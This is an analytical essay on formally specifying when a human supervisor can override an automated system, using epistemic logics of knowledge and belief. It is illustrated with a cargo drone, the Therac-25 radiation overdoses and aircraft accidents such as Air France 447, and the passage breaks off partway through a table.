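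where p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does. The machine may then not perform a again until the supervisor permits it. One of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected has a similar effect. After a failure, a robot may resume autonomous operation only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

For a takeover, the engineer also has to interpret "partial or full manual control" and the operational goals. Because control may be partial, each control action needs its own proposition, such as ctrl_h(release) and ctrl_h(steer), instead of a single ctrl_h. The supervisor can then take charge of the load while the machine keeps flying. If the goal clause means she must be able to finish the job, H_h F goal must hold from the moment she takes control.

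### Probabilities and costs instead of knowledge

Some recent work on override does not mention knowledge. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats the human and the machine as a team that shares one cost function and decides at each step who should be in control. If the machine is in control and the human tries to take over, she succeeds with probability q, or with certainty if the machine asks to hand over at the same time. Switching adds c_h to the cost for the human's effort and c_m for the machine's.

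Let L be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control. A lone override costs c_h and saves qL on average, so it is worthwhile if L is at least c_h/q. A joint handoff costs another c_m and saves the remaining (1 − q)L, so it is better than a lone override if L exceeds c_m/(1 − q). A lone override is therefore the best choice when

c_h/q ≤ L ≤ c_m/(1 − q)

No value of L satisfies this unless q ≥ c_h/(c_h + c_m). In one example, c_h = 0.35 and c_m = 0.2, which puts the threshold at about 0.64, so the human should never override alone if her attempts succeed less often than that.

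The published rule for joint handoffs does not compare handing over with doing nothing, which leaves the machine in control. With the same costs and q = 0.4, it recommends a handoff that costs 0.55, even though doing nothing would cost only 0.4.

The companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), applies the model to a simulated drone that has to descend to a target altitude. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with the paper's switching rule, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. Switching whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. The "human" was a second control program, and the researchers set q by hand for each phase of the descent.

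In this paper, q is the likelihood that the human exercises her override, not the likelihood that her attempt succeeds. But the formulas stay the same, so in the model she bears the full cost of switching even when she does not intervene.

Neither meaning of q measures whether the supervisor intervenes at the right times. Suppose the drop area is occupied on 10% of flights. One supervisor blocks exactly those releases. Another blocks 10% of releases at random, so she misses nine out of ten disallowed ones. Both have q = 0.1 in the second sense. Making q depend on the system's state, which Banik and Hovakimyan leave to future work, would distinguish the two supervisors. But q would still describe how often a supervisor intervenes, so an engineer could not tell whether a low value is due to inattention or a display that omits the relevant fact. *Flip-Team* also leaves to future work the case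 where the human and the machine have different information, which is the main concern of the epistemic approach.

The knowledge formulas, in turn, give a one-in-a-million world the same weight as an everyday one, and they do not cover how often a supervisor acts on what she knows or whether an allowed takeover is worth the effort. An engineer could use the formulas to check that the display and the buttons make a correct override possible, and an estimate of q to predict how often the supervisor will use them.

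### From system goals to requirements that engineers can verify

Translating one sentence about a drone took many decisions, and researchers describe the same difficulty across the field. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) list ten open problems that came out of a British workshop on autonomous systems, several of which directly affect override. Engineers lack good ways to specify human behaviour, which varies from person to person. They may not understand the environment well enough to know which of its properties they can rely on. It can also be hard to establish whether a system fulfils the real intent behind a requirement.

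Their example of an incomplete specification is the requirement that a warehouse robot never hit a wall. A program that tries to build a controller from this requirement reports that none exists, because the specification allows the walls to move into the robot. The engineer has to add the assumption that walls stand still.

The drone's formula needs assumptions of this kind too. H_h requires a plan that works whatever the other agents do, including the environment. If the radio link can fail at any moment, no remote button guarantees a stop, and the requirement cannot be satisfied. The engineer can either assume that the link works, in which case the proof does not cover flights on which it fails, or again have the drone release its load only with permission.

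Requirements can also conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated car in a busy market square, where the safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, but the car might make progress only by creeping forward. A stop button does not resolve this conflict, because the supervisor also has to know how long a wait is acceptable. Like Mavridou and colleagues, they deliberately postpone formalisation until people better understand what to specify.

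*Beyond Human Error*, an undated problem statement from the US Naval Postgraduate School's robotics consortium, CRUSER, goes further. It says that no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to software or control requirements that engineers can formalise and verify, particularly for human-machine teams. CRUSER had a reason to emphasise this gap, since the statement also lists possible sources of funding. The claim is too strong if taken literally, because Petzold and von Hanxleden generate formulas automatically from a hazard analysis. But their formulas constrain the controller's commands, and an engineer still has to add by hand what the supervisor must know and which actions she must know how to perform.

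## Modelling an operator with limited and mistaken knowledge

The requirements so far use K_h, under which the supervisor knows everything that follows from her local state. Suppose the drone's console shows that the battery is at 36%, that home is 9 km away and that each kilometre uses 3% of the charge. The rules forbid flying further out unless the drone could get home with 10% left. It would get home with 9%, so flying on is disallowed. K_h dis(fly on) becomes true as soon as these figures appear, even if she never does the calculation.

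Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace it to two rules. One makes a person know whatever follows from what she knows:

(K_h p ∧ K_h(p → q)) → K_h q

The other makes the operator know every logical truth, however long its proof. Moses and Shamo repeat Konolige's remark that a chess player who could reason without limit would know the result of the game after the first move. A model in which the operator never draws a conclusion would be just as unrealistic. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) therefore describes a solution as a balance between idealisation and agents' real logical abilities.

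K_h also cannot express mistaken beliefs, because nobody can know something false. An engineer can use it to say that a driver with a broken brake-fluid light does not know that the fluid is sufficient, but not that she wrongly believes it is. The difference matters for override because a supervisor who is wrongly sure, unlike one who is unsure, sees no reason to check.

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid omniscience. In one of them, *awareness*, a person knows p only if p is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of p. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (2024) uses this approach to separate the knowledge people can use at a given moment from the rest. Awareness would suit a driver who has never considered that a bulb could fail. But adding it to K_h can only remove knowledge from the driver, so the model still cannot represent her false conclusion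 that the brakes are fine.

*Impossible worlds* let a person consider situations in which the laws of logic fail. With *algorithmic knowledge*, she knows p if a procedure she can run returns "yes" for p. The *syntactic* approach lists the formulas she knows in each world. Moses and Shamo chose a list, which can be as short as the engineer likes and can contain falsehoods. Halpern and Pucella point out that anyone using such a list must explain where it comes from. Moses and Shamo compute it from the operator's local state in three steps.

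### From the display to a conclusion

The first step is a function f_h. It takes the operator's local state l and returns her *explicit knowledge*, the basic propositions (or their negations) that she reads directly from the interface. Next, a function a_h adds *automatic* conclusions, which take her almost no effort, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger. It never removes anything. Finally, she applies a fixed set of inferences D_h, which represents her mental model of the system. Each inference has the form "if p₁, …, p_k are all in the set, conclude φ". She applies them all once, and she cannot use the conclusions as premises for further inferences. If d_h stands for this single round, then her *bounded knowledge* is

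Θ_h(l) = d_h(a_h(f_h(l)))

The formula K̂_h φ is true at a point if φ is among the results for the operator's local state there. Moses and Shamo call the combination of f_h, a_h and D_h an *epistemic setup*.

They illustrate it with a pilot on final approach whose cockpit has one indicator for the flaps and one for the landing gear.

| Step | What the pilot has afterwards |
|---|---|
| f_h, explicit | "the flaps are not fully extended", "the wheels are up" |
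| a_h, automatic | the same, and "the aircraft is not configured for landing" |
| D_h, one round | the same, and "go around", meaning climb away and prepare the landing again |

The inference in the last row comes from her training, which taught her that the flaps must be full and the wheels locked down on final approach. The example is slightly incomplete, because the functions can use only what is in her local state, and neither indicator shows that she is on final approach. An engineer would have to add something like her altitude and distance from the runway to that state.

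Moses and Shamo count the system's behaviour as acceptable as long as the pilot can go around. If she cannot, the state is bad and she has to recognise that. Suppose she has too little fuel to go around. She might be able to infer "I cannot go around" from the fuel gauge, and "this state is bad" from "not configured" and "I cannot go around". She cannot chain these two inferences in one round, so K̂_h bad is false although K_h bad is true. The airline could train her to infer "bad" from the fuel reading and the wheel position in one step. The manufacturer could also fit a lamp that lights when there is too little fuel to go around, which would make the intermediate conclusion explicit.

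Moses and Shamo justify the limit of one round by the need for timely decisions, but they leave open how many separate inferences a person can make in that round. The definition of a_h also allows an engineer to evade the limit by declaring a long calculation automatic, so the model is only as realistic as the evidence for what operators do without effort. The results can also be inconsistent. If two fuel gauges disagree and the pilot believes both, she "knows" both that there is enough fuel and that there is not.

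### Soundness, adequacy and a test for designs

Moses and Shamo set two standards for a setup. It is *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true, which they define by two conditions:

- At every point, her explicit and automatic knowledge is true.
- For every inference in D_h, the conclusion is true at every point where the premises are true.

The broken brake-fluid light violates the first condition if the driver takes an unlit light to mean that the fluid is sufficient. Believing a false rule would violate the second condition.

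Let *bad* be the proposition that the system's behaviour is unacceptable. A setup is *adequate* if it is sound and the formula bad → K̂_h bad holds at every point, so that the operator recognises every bad state. For a particular control action *a*, an engineer can replace *bad* with dis(a).

Their main theorem connects the two kinds of knowledge. If a setup is sound, then

K̂_h φ → K_h φ

holds at every point. To prove it, suppose that the operator concludes φ at some point, and take any other point that she cannot distinguish from it. Her local state is the same there, and the three steps depend on nothing else, so she concludes φ there too. If φ is explicit or automatic, the first soundness condition makes it true at that other point. If φ comes from an inference, the first condition makes the premises true there and the second makes φ true. So φ is true at every point that she cannot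 distinguish from the actual one, which is what K_h φ means.

The contrapositive of the theorem gives a test for designs. If a bad state looks the same to the operator as a good one, K_h bad is false in the bad state, so no sound setup contains K̂_h bad and no setup is adequate. Training can change her inferences and make more of them automatic, but any inference that led her to recognise the bad state would also lead her to judge the good one bad.

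The converse also holds, though Moses and Shamo do not discuss it. If K_h bad is true in every bad state, let f_h deliver *bad* in exactly those local states in which *bad* is always true. This setup is sound and adequate, but it may demand more than a person can do, for instance if the only sign of trouble is an odd combination of readings on 200 dials. A design that passes the test displays the necessary information, but the engineer still has to show that a person can extract it.

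### The accidents at Tyler

The Therac-25 accidents that Moses and Shamo analyse happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct them from court and government records. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and pressed return to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

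The machine stopped almost at once. It displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam hit the patient again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

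The machine needed about eight seconds to set its bending magnets. A routine was supposed to check for edits during that time, but it cleared the flag that triggered this check after the first of several short delays. If the operator then changed the beam type and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were set, the routine missed the change. Another routine detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the machine combined an electron turntable with X-ray beam settings. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that this was so dangerous because X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current to make up for a filter on the turntable that absorbs much of the beam. In electron mode, that filter is out of the way.

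The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the fault after the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and found that the fault depended on how fast the operator edited. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

### Two runs with the same screen

Moses and Shamo's model is much simpler. The operator's local state records whether the screen shows no data, the initial data or edited data, and whether the machine appears to be not ready, ready or treating. A state is bad if the machine is treating the patient without having processed the operator's edit. The proof compares two runs.

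| Time | Bad run | Screen | Good run | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing entered | no data, not ready | nothing entered | no data, not ready |
| 1 | operator has entered data | initial data, not ready | operator has entered data | initial data, not ready |
| 2 | operator has edited while the machine processed the old data | edited data, ready | machine has processed the data | initial data, ready |
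| 3 | **treatment begins on the old data** | edited data, treating | operator has edited | edited data, not ready |
| 4 | | | machine has processed the edit | edited data, ready |
| 5 | | | treatment begins on the new data | edited data, treating |

At time 3 of the bad run, the operator's local state is the same as at time 5 of the good run, so she does not know that the state is bad. By the theorem, no setup for this machine is adequate.

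The setup that Moses and Shamo ascribe to the operator is unsound. At time 2 of the bad run, she concludes from the word "ready" that the machine is ready to treat, which is false because it has not processed her edit. They could have had her conclude only that the screen displays "ready". That setup would be sound, but she would still not recognise the bad state.

In this model, *bad* becomes true only when treatment begins, which is too late for an override. At Tyler, the machine cut off the beam after 0.3 seconds, before any operator could have reacted. The proposition dis(treat) is more useful because it is true at time 2 of the bad run, before treatment begins, and false at time 4 of the good run. But the screen is also the same at those two points, so the operator cannot know in time that she should withhold treatment.

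The result depends on how little the operator remembers. The two runs look different before the end, because in the good run the screen goes back to "not ready" after the edit. If her local state included every earlier screen, she could tell the runs apart, and the proof would fail.

Suppose, similarly, that the real machine misses every edit that takes less than eight seconds, and that the operator's local state includes how long she took. After a quick edit, K_h dis(treat) is then true, because the machine has missed the edit in every world where she was that quick. But K̂_h dis(treat) is false, because she does not know how to infer radiation dose from typing speed, a connection the physicist discovered only after a long investigation. In this version of the model training *would* help, since the hospital could teach her to re-enter everything after a quick correction. An engineer therefore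 has to include everything the operator could notice, on or off the screen, in the local state before concluding from the test that training is useless.

### What the screen said after the beam came on

Once the beam had come on, the real screen differed from that of a normal treatment by showing "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units. The model includes neither. The message and the reading could have prevented the first patient's second exposure, but the operator had no way to interpret them correctly. A sheet on the machine explained the message only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, so even an operator who understood the message could not have concluded from it that the patient had received an overdose. The reading was wrong because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors.

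Her belief that an overdose was virtually impossible made things worse. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that she believed this because her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms". In Moses and Shamo's terms, D_h contained a false inference from "the machine has paused" to "the patient is safe". That inference had held every time before. Malfunction messages were common, and most were unrelated to patient safety. On some days another clinic averaged 40, which it attributed to low dose rates. The machine also let an operator resume with a single key up to five times before it required a reset.

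In an adequate setup, the operator has a distinctive signal and a correct inference from it. The operator at Tyler had neither before the first exposure, and before the second she had a signal but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Changing the screen

Moses and Shamo propose that an edit should disable the machine and turn the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the new data. Their article refers to a theorem about this design, but the appendix gives only an informal argument. The proof is short. Let *done* mean that the machine has processed the latest data, so that dis(treat) ↔ ¬done. The new design has to guarantee two things:

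1. The indicator is red exactly when *done* is false.
2. Treatment cannot begin while the indicator is red.

Suppose the operator reads a red indicator as ¬done and any other as *done*, and can make only one inference, from ¬done to dis(treat). The setup is sound because what she reads is always true by the first guarantee, and what she infers is true by the definition of dis(treat). It is also adequate for dis(treat), because the indicator is red whenever treatment is disallowed, and she then infers that it is disallowed. The second guarantee ensures that *bad* never becomes true, so the original condition, bad → K̂_h bad, holds trivially.

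The first guarantee is harder to provide than it looks. An indicator controlled by the routine that prepared the beam would have shown "ready" at Tyler, because that routine never registered the edit. The corrected beam type was in the machine's memory, but, as Leveson and Turner note, the software apparently had no check that would have found the mismatch. The indicator therefore has to depend on a comparison between the values on the screen and the settings of the beam.

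AECL's first remedy changed the possible runs but not the screen. Four days after the second accident, it sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and fix the switch open with electrical tape. Without the key, an operator who made a mistake had to re-enter the whole prescription. In the model, this removes the edit and therefore the bad run, so the operator no longer has a bad run to recognise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards, or explain why the key should be disabled. Operators who read the letter had one fewer way to cause an overdose, but they could still believe that overdoses were impossible.

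A proof about the repaired screen also covers only the runs in the model, and Moses and Shamo assume the machine does not malfunction in other ways. In January 1987, an unrelated fault caused a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, to give a patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A counter that could hold values only up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a test routine, and whenever it was zero the software skipped a check on the turntable's position. The operator gave a command while the counter was zero, and the console showed "beam ready". An indicator that turned red only for unprocessed edits would not have warned the operator.

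The final corrective plan of July 1987 gave operators better information and made safety depend less on what they knew. It replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones and added a visible signal of the turntable's position. Operators would have to re-enter all the parameters after any interruption related to dose measurement. The plan also added a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that could shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner draw the same lesson as the design test, that operators cannot be made responsible for checking the software unless they have some means of detecting errors. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson found that software still often replaces hardware safeguards in safety-critical systems.

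### Unread displays and slow conclusions

Moses and Shamo assume that the operator perceives what the display shows and reaches her conclusions the instant it changes. They acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications.

There is strong evidence that operators don't always notice what a system shows them. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe research on vigilance that began in the Second World War, when sonar operators missed weak signals late in their watch. Later work found that staying vigilant takes a lot of mental effort. People also miss more failures of an automated system when the system is more reliable. This creates a problem for designers, because operators may stop looking at a display that is almost always right.

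To represent lapses of attention, the operator's local state should contain what she has seen, rather than what the screen shows. Adjusting f_h is not enough, because it always gives the same result for the same local state. If that state were what the screen shows, she would either always read the red lamp or never read it. With the local state changed to what she has seen, an operator who has not looked cannot distinguish a world where the lamp is red from one where it is green. K_h dis(a) is then false in the red-lamp world, so the design fails the test. To pass, the designer might add an alarm that she can hear without looking, or have the machine wait until she responds. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) models the effort of finding things out more generally, with agents who use up limited resources to get information.

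Inference takes time too. The earlier requirement gave the supervisor d seconds to stop a pending action. An engineer can reserve the first d₁ of them for reaching the conclusion:

G((pending(a) ∧ dis(a)) → F≤d₁ K̂_h dis(a))

She then has d − d₁ seconds left for the override. The value of d₁ depends on what else is happening. Wang and Pinto describe a short period after one stimulus when people respond badly to the next, so d₁ must be longer for two alarms in quick succession than for either alone. They also cite a law that decisions take longer when there are more options.

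### Finding out what an operator knows

An engineer can calculate K_h from a model of the system, but K̂_h depends on facts about people, which human-factors researchers study under the name *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's widely used account, which Wang and Pinto summarise, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The first corresponds roughly to explicit knowledge and the second to automatic conclusions and inferences. The third is the most valuable for an override, because the operator has to veto an action before it happens.

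Researchers can test situation awareness by stopping a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions. For the drone, they might ask whether anyone is in the drop area and whether release is allowed.

Questioning a supervisor with the screens blank partly tests her memory, and she may have forgotten a reading but still know exactly where to find it. If the screens stay on, the question may direct her to a lamp she had been ignoring or prompt an inference she would not otherwise have made. People who expect questions may also pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night shift.

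A supervisor can also answer correctly without knowing that her answer is true. With the original drone display, a supervisor who answers "clear" whenever she sees green will always be right as long as the detector works, even though she cannot rule out that it has failed. The centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident, and on almost any of those occasions its operator would have been correct if she had said that the machine was using the data on her screen. To find out whether a supervisor *knows* something, researchers have to test her in situations where it is false but everything else is as similar as the real system allows. If she gives the same answer there, her earlier correct answers were not knowledge.

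Researchers cannot infer what an operator knows from behaviour alone. Wang and Pinto note that operators sometimes make poor decisions even with excellent situation awareness, so a missed override does not prove ignorance. A well-timed override does not prove knowledge either, because the operator may have guessed.

Some critics dismiss situation awareness, along with workload, trust and complacency, as "folk models" that appeal to common sense but have little scientific basis. Defenders point to many experiments and computational models. Wang and Pinto side with the defenders for engineering purposes, though they concede that such states are hard to define precisely or measure directly. They also found very little work that uses logic to model what human operators know and believe, apart from a few studies such as those that apply logics of belief to pilots.

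To specify D_h, researchers need to know which inferences an operator would make. Wang and Pinto describe a proposal by Crow and colleagues to build a mental model from questionnaires, then refine and verify it until they reach the smallest safe model. Extracting an accurate model from a person remains difficult. It is easier to calculate which inferences an adequate setup needs and test whether operators make them. The repaired Therac-25 requires the operator to make only one, from a red indicator to "do not treat".

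Even a single inference takes many trials to confirm, because adequacy requires the operator to recognise *every* bad state. If she recognises the problem in all of 299 independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident that she misses it less than 1% of the time under those conditions. If they run only ten trials and she recognises it in all of them, the result is still compatible with her missing it a quarter of the time.

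## Proofs about operators and controllers that act on beliefs

Trials with operators show how often people recognise a bad state. Another approach infers what an operator must have believed from what she did. The knowledge of preconditions theorem does not cover a pilot who acts on a false belief, but logics that represent both knowledge and belief can describe such cases. Researchers have used these logics to analyse accidents and to prove that a controller is safe even though it acts on inexact readings.

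### Knowledge, belief and safe action

The master's thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* combined logics of knowledge, belief and safe action into Agent Safety Logic. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe then applied this logic to several air accidents. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) extended it to Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, in which actions change the state of the world.

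In the dynamic version, the pilot can perform an action a only if pre(a) is true, and a is safe only if pre_s(a) is true. If the specification forbids exactly the unsafe actions, pre_s(a) is the negation of dis(a). Besides K_h and B_h, the logic has four operators for actions.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [a] p | p is true whenever the pilot has performed a |
| [a, S] p | p is true whenever the pilot has performed a safely |
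| ⟨a⟩ p | the pilot performs a, and p is true afterwards |
| ⟨a, S⟩ p | the pilot performs a safely, and p is true afterwards |

Knowledge is weaker here than in S5. Whatever the pilot knows is true, but she need not know what she knows or what she does not know. Her beliefs are consistent, and she is right about what her beliefs are. Five more axioms link the operators.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
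| K_h p → B_h p | she believes whatever she knows |
| B_h p → B_h K_h p | if she believes something, she believes that she knows it |
| B_h p → K_h B_h p | she knows what she believes |
| [a] p → [a, S] p | whatever always follows a also follows a safe performance of a |
| ⟨a⟩ p → B_h ⟨a, S⟩ p | she performs an action only if she believes it is safe |

The last axiom lets an observer infer a belief from an action. The accident analyses use it only with p = *true*, where it has the meaning in the table. For other choices of p it is too strong. If pulling back the stick will stall the aircraft, the axiom implies that the pilot believes she can safely pull back *and* stall. Also, ⟨a⟩ *true* means only that she *can* perform a in the formal semantics, but the analyses rely on it meaning that she does. Below, does_h(a) stands for that intended meaning.

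### What an unsafe action reveals

Suppose the pilot performs a when it is unsafe.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | does_h(a) | her input |
| 2 | ¬pre_s(a) | the actual state of the aircraft |
| 3 | B_h pre_s(a) | she acts only if she believes the action is safe |
| 4 | ¬K_h pre_s(a) | step 2, because nobody knows a falsehood |
| 5 | B_h K_h pre_s(a) | step 3, because she believes that she knows it |
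| 6 | ¬K_h ¬K_h pre_s(a) | step 5, because her beliefs are consistent and include all she knows |

The pilot does not know that the action is safe (step 4), and she does not know that she lacks this knowledge (step 6). A pilot in this position has no reason to look at another instrument.

The same argument can be used to identify the information a pilot is missing. If pre_s(a) is a list of conditions, a pilot who believes the whole list believes each condition. A computer can check each condition against the state of the aircraft, and the pilot is wrong about any that are false. Ahrenbach applies this to Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in 1992. Faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a bank to the left, so he rolled steeply to the right. In the model, this was safe only if the backup indicator also showed a left bank, and it did not. For Asiana flight 214, which hit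 an embankment in front of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, the false condition was that a protection in the automatic throttle was on.

Ahrenbach derives two requirements from these cases, which in the notation used here are

- *unsafety delivery*: dis(a) → K_h dis(a)
- *safety negative introspection*: dis(a) → K_h ¬K_h ¬dis(a)

Unsafety delivery is the condition for exact override. Safety negative introspection is weaker and requires only that, when the action is disallowed, the operator knows that she does not know it to be allowed. A drone supervisor who sees a green display and remembers that detectors can fail meets this weaker condition but not unsafety delivery.

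The weaker requirement matters for the cautious rule, under which a supervisor blocks an action unless she knows it is allowed. To follow that rule, she has to notice when she does not know whether an action is allowed. A supervisor who makes the error in step 6 will let a disallowed action through and think she has followed the rule.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and at the same time the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed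 to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Ahrenbach models the start of this sequence.

| | In the model | In the accident record |
|---|---|---|
| Control law | Alternate Law 2 | changed from normal to alternate |
| Left and standby airspeed | both very slow | the left fell from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby fell moments later |
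| Right airspeed | correct | not on the flight recorder |
| Input | hard nose-up | nose-up, raising the pitch to 11° within ten seconds |
| The other co-pilot | no part | said "alternate law protections" 11 seconds after the disconnection |

In the model, the nose-up input is safe only in normal law with all three airspeeds at cruising speed. That condition was false, so by the six steps the pilot did not know that it was true, and did not know that he did not know this.

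Ahrenbach checked this with Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and rules. Coq also checked a general theorem that covers any agent, input and readings. The code declares the action operators without defining them and assumes the axioms about them. Coq therefore confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it could not test whether pilots obey them.

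The record casts doubt on parts of the model. The pilot flying sat on the right, so the model relies on a guess for the reading in front of him. The BEA says the speed on his side became valid "again" about a minute after the disconnection, so it was wrong for at least part of that minute.

The safety condition also combines too many claims into one belief. If the pilot believed them all, he believed that the three airspeeds agreed. Yet his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" just before mentioning alternate law, and the nose-up input continued. A condition containing only the claim "stall protection is active" would lead to a more plausible conclusion.

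Even then, the proof would not show why he believed it. He may have missed the change of law, although his colleague announced it and then read it out from the warning display. Or he may have known about the change but not that it removed the protection. A better display might help in the first case, but in the second he needed training. He may instead have pulled back by reflex, with no belief about safety, a possibility that the axiom about acting excludes by assumption. The record does not support Ahrenbach's claim that a mistaken belief in normal law is the only explanation for the input.

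### Objections from the ARIAS project

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed criticism of Agent Safety Logic in an appendix to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, the final report of the NASA-funded ARIAS project. They rebuilt the original, static logic in another proof assistant, PVS, and repeated its analysis of Air India flight 855. In that accident, the captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right, so he banked steeply to the left and crashed.

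In the static logic, an action is simply a proposition q, such as "the pilot commands a steep left bank". The PVS version leads to the theorem

q → B_h K_h p

where p is meant to be the condition that makes the action safe, here "all the artificial horizons indicate a steep right bank". But no axiom connects p with q. Alves and colleagues point out that p could just as well be "today is Christmas Day". On any other day, the logic would then blame the crash on the captain's failure to know that he did not know the date.

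The problem is worse than they say, because an analyst can apply the theorem to both p and ¬p and conclude that a captain who banks left believes both. The logic also has an axiom that beliefs are consistent, so the axioms in the PVS version contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from them. The dynamic logic avoids this because pre_s(a) gives each action its own condition. An engineer could still write a silly condition, but a reviewer could see it.

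Alves and colleagues also argue that a false belief explains the Air India crash better than a lack of negative introspection (knowing what one does not know). The captain believed the aircraft had banked right when it had not. This explanation is simpler because steps 1 to 3 above establish the false belief without mentioning knowledge. It is also more informative because the remaining steps derive the lack of introspection from the false belief.

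Their more fundamental objection concerns the accidents themselves. Ahrenbach and Goodloe had given the same diagnosis for Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperu flight 603, which took off with blocked air-data sensors. Alves and colleagues reply that the pilots in both cases knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them. This undermines inferring belief from action. Pilots have to do something with the controls, and if they know of no safe option, their input does not show that they believe it is safe.

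Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that responds to an unsafe input by identifying which readings the pilot is unaware of, then dimming everything else on the display until the pilot corrects the input. Alves and colleagues would instead have the automation compare the redundant instruments itself, remove the source of the pilot's false belief, or challenge the action directly. Their alternative to Ahrenbach's approach stores the pilot's beliefs as ordinary variables in a small state model. An automatic search of this model found a four-step path to a stall. They consider both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject.

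### Whether people know what they do not know

The appendix also calls the choice of axioms contrived. Agent Safety Logic leaves out the standard axiom of negative introspection, ¬K_h p → K_h ¬K_h p, and is then used to attribute accidents to a lack of negative introspection. Including the axiom would rule out that diagnosis.

Adding negative introspection, however, would have a more drastic effect. Suppose the pilot believes p. By the same reasoning as in steps 3 to 6, ¬K_h ¬K_h p is true, and negative introspection turns this into K_h p. Every belief would then be knowledge and therefore true. Since pilots in this logic act only when they believe an action is safe, no pilot could do anything unsafe.

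Alves and colleagues blame the axiom B_h p → B_h K_h p, which they describe as the reverse of one of Hintikka's. They give two versions of Hintikka's axiom. The first, B_h K_h p → B_h p, follows from the principle that whatever is known is true. The second, B_h p → K_h B_h p, is an axiom of the dynamic logic. Neither conflicts with the axiom they criticise.

An engineer could drop that axiom and keep negative introspection. A pilot who wrongly believes that stall protection is active would then know that she does not know this. That describes someone acting on a guess, so leaving out negative introspection seems the better choice for modeling a supervisor who is wrongly sure.

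Alves and colleagues mention a compromise that they did not examine, which requires negative introspection only for true propositions:

p → (¬K_h p → K_h ¬K_h p)

The accident analyses still hold, because pre_s(a) is false in all of them. But the argument that showed every belief to be knowledge still works for true beliefs. A drone supervisor who correctly guesses that the drop area is clear would count as knowing it.

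The appendix seems to have had no direct reply. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does call negative introspection for knowledge "clearly invalid for humans", which supports leaving it out. The same paper, though, attacks the axioms for belief that the dynamic logic uses. It considers agents who can think about sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then p". For them, the usual axioms lead to a version of Löb's theorem:

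B_h(B_h p → p) → B_h p

It is a theorem that if an agent believes that her belief in p would be correct, she believes p. Let p be a contradiction. Her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe p, which makes "if I believe p, then p" trivially true. The logic can prove this conditional, so she believes it. By the theorem, she then believes the contradiction after all.

The accident proofs do not depend on such sentences, because their safety conditions concern control laws and airspeeds. Ahrenbach warns that common knowledge is also self-referential, since C p appears in its own definition. This kind of self-reference causes no contradiction, because any set of runs with local states satisfies both the S5 axioms and the definition of common knowledge.

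### Beliefs about a moving aircraft

Dynamic Agent Safety Logic divides instrument readings into coarse steps, so one value might represent any pitch between 0° and 10°. This is enough to explain a past input, but not to prove that an aircraft will stay above the ground. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, use real numbers and continuous motion instead. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) They were responding to three accidents, including Air France 447, in which sensor failures led pilots to false beliefs and a total of 574 people died.

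Their logic, d4L, extends an earlier one for programs that control physical processes.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | sets x to 5 |
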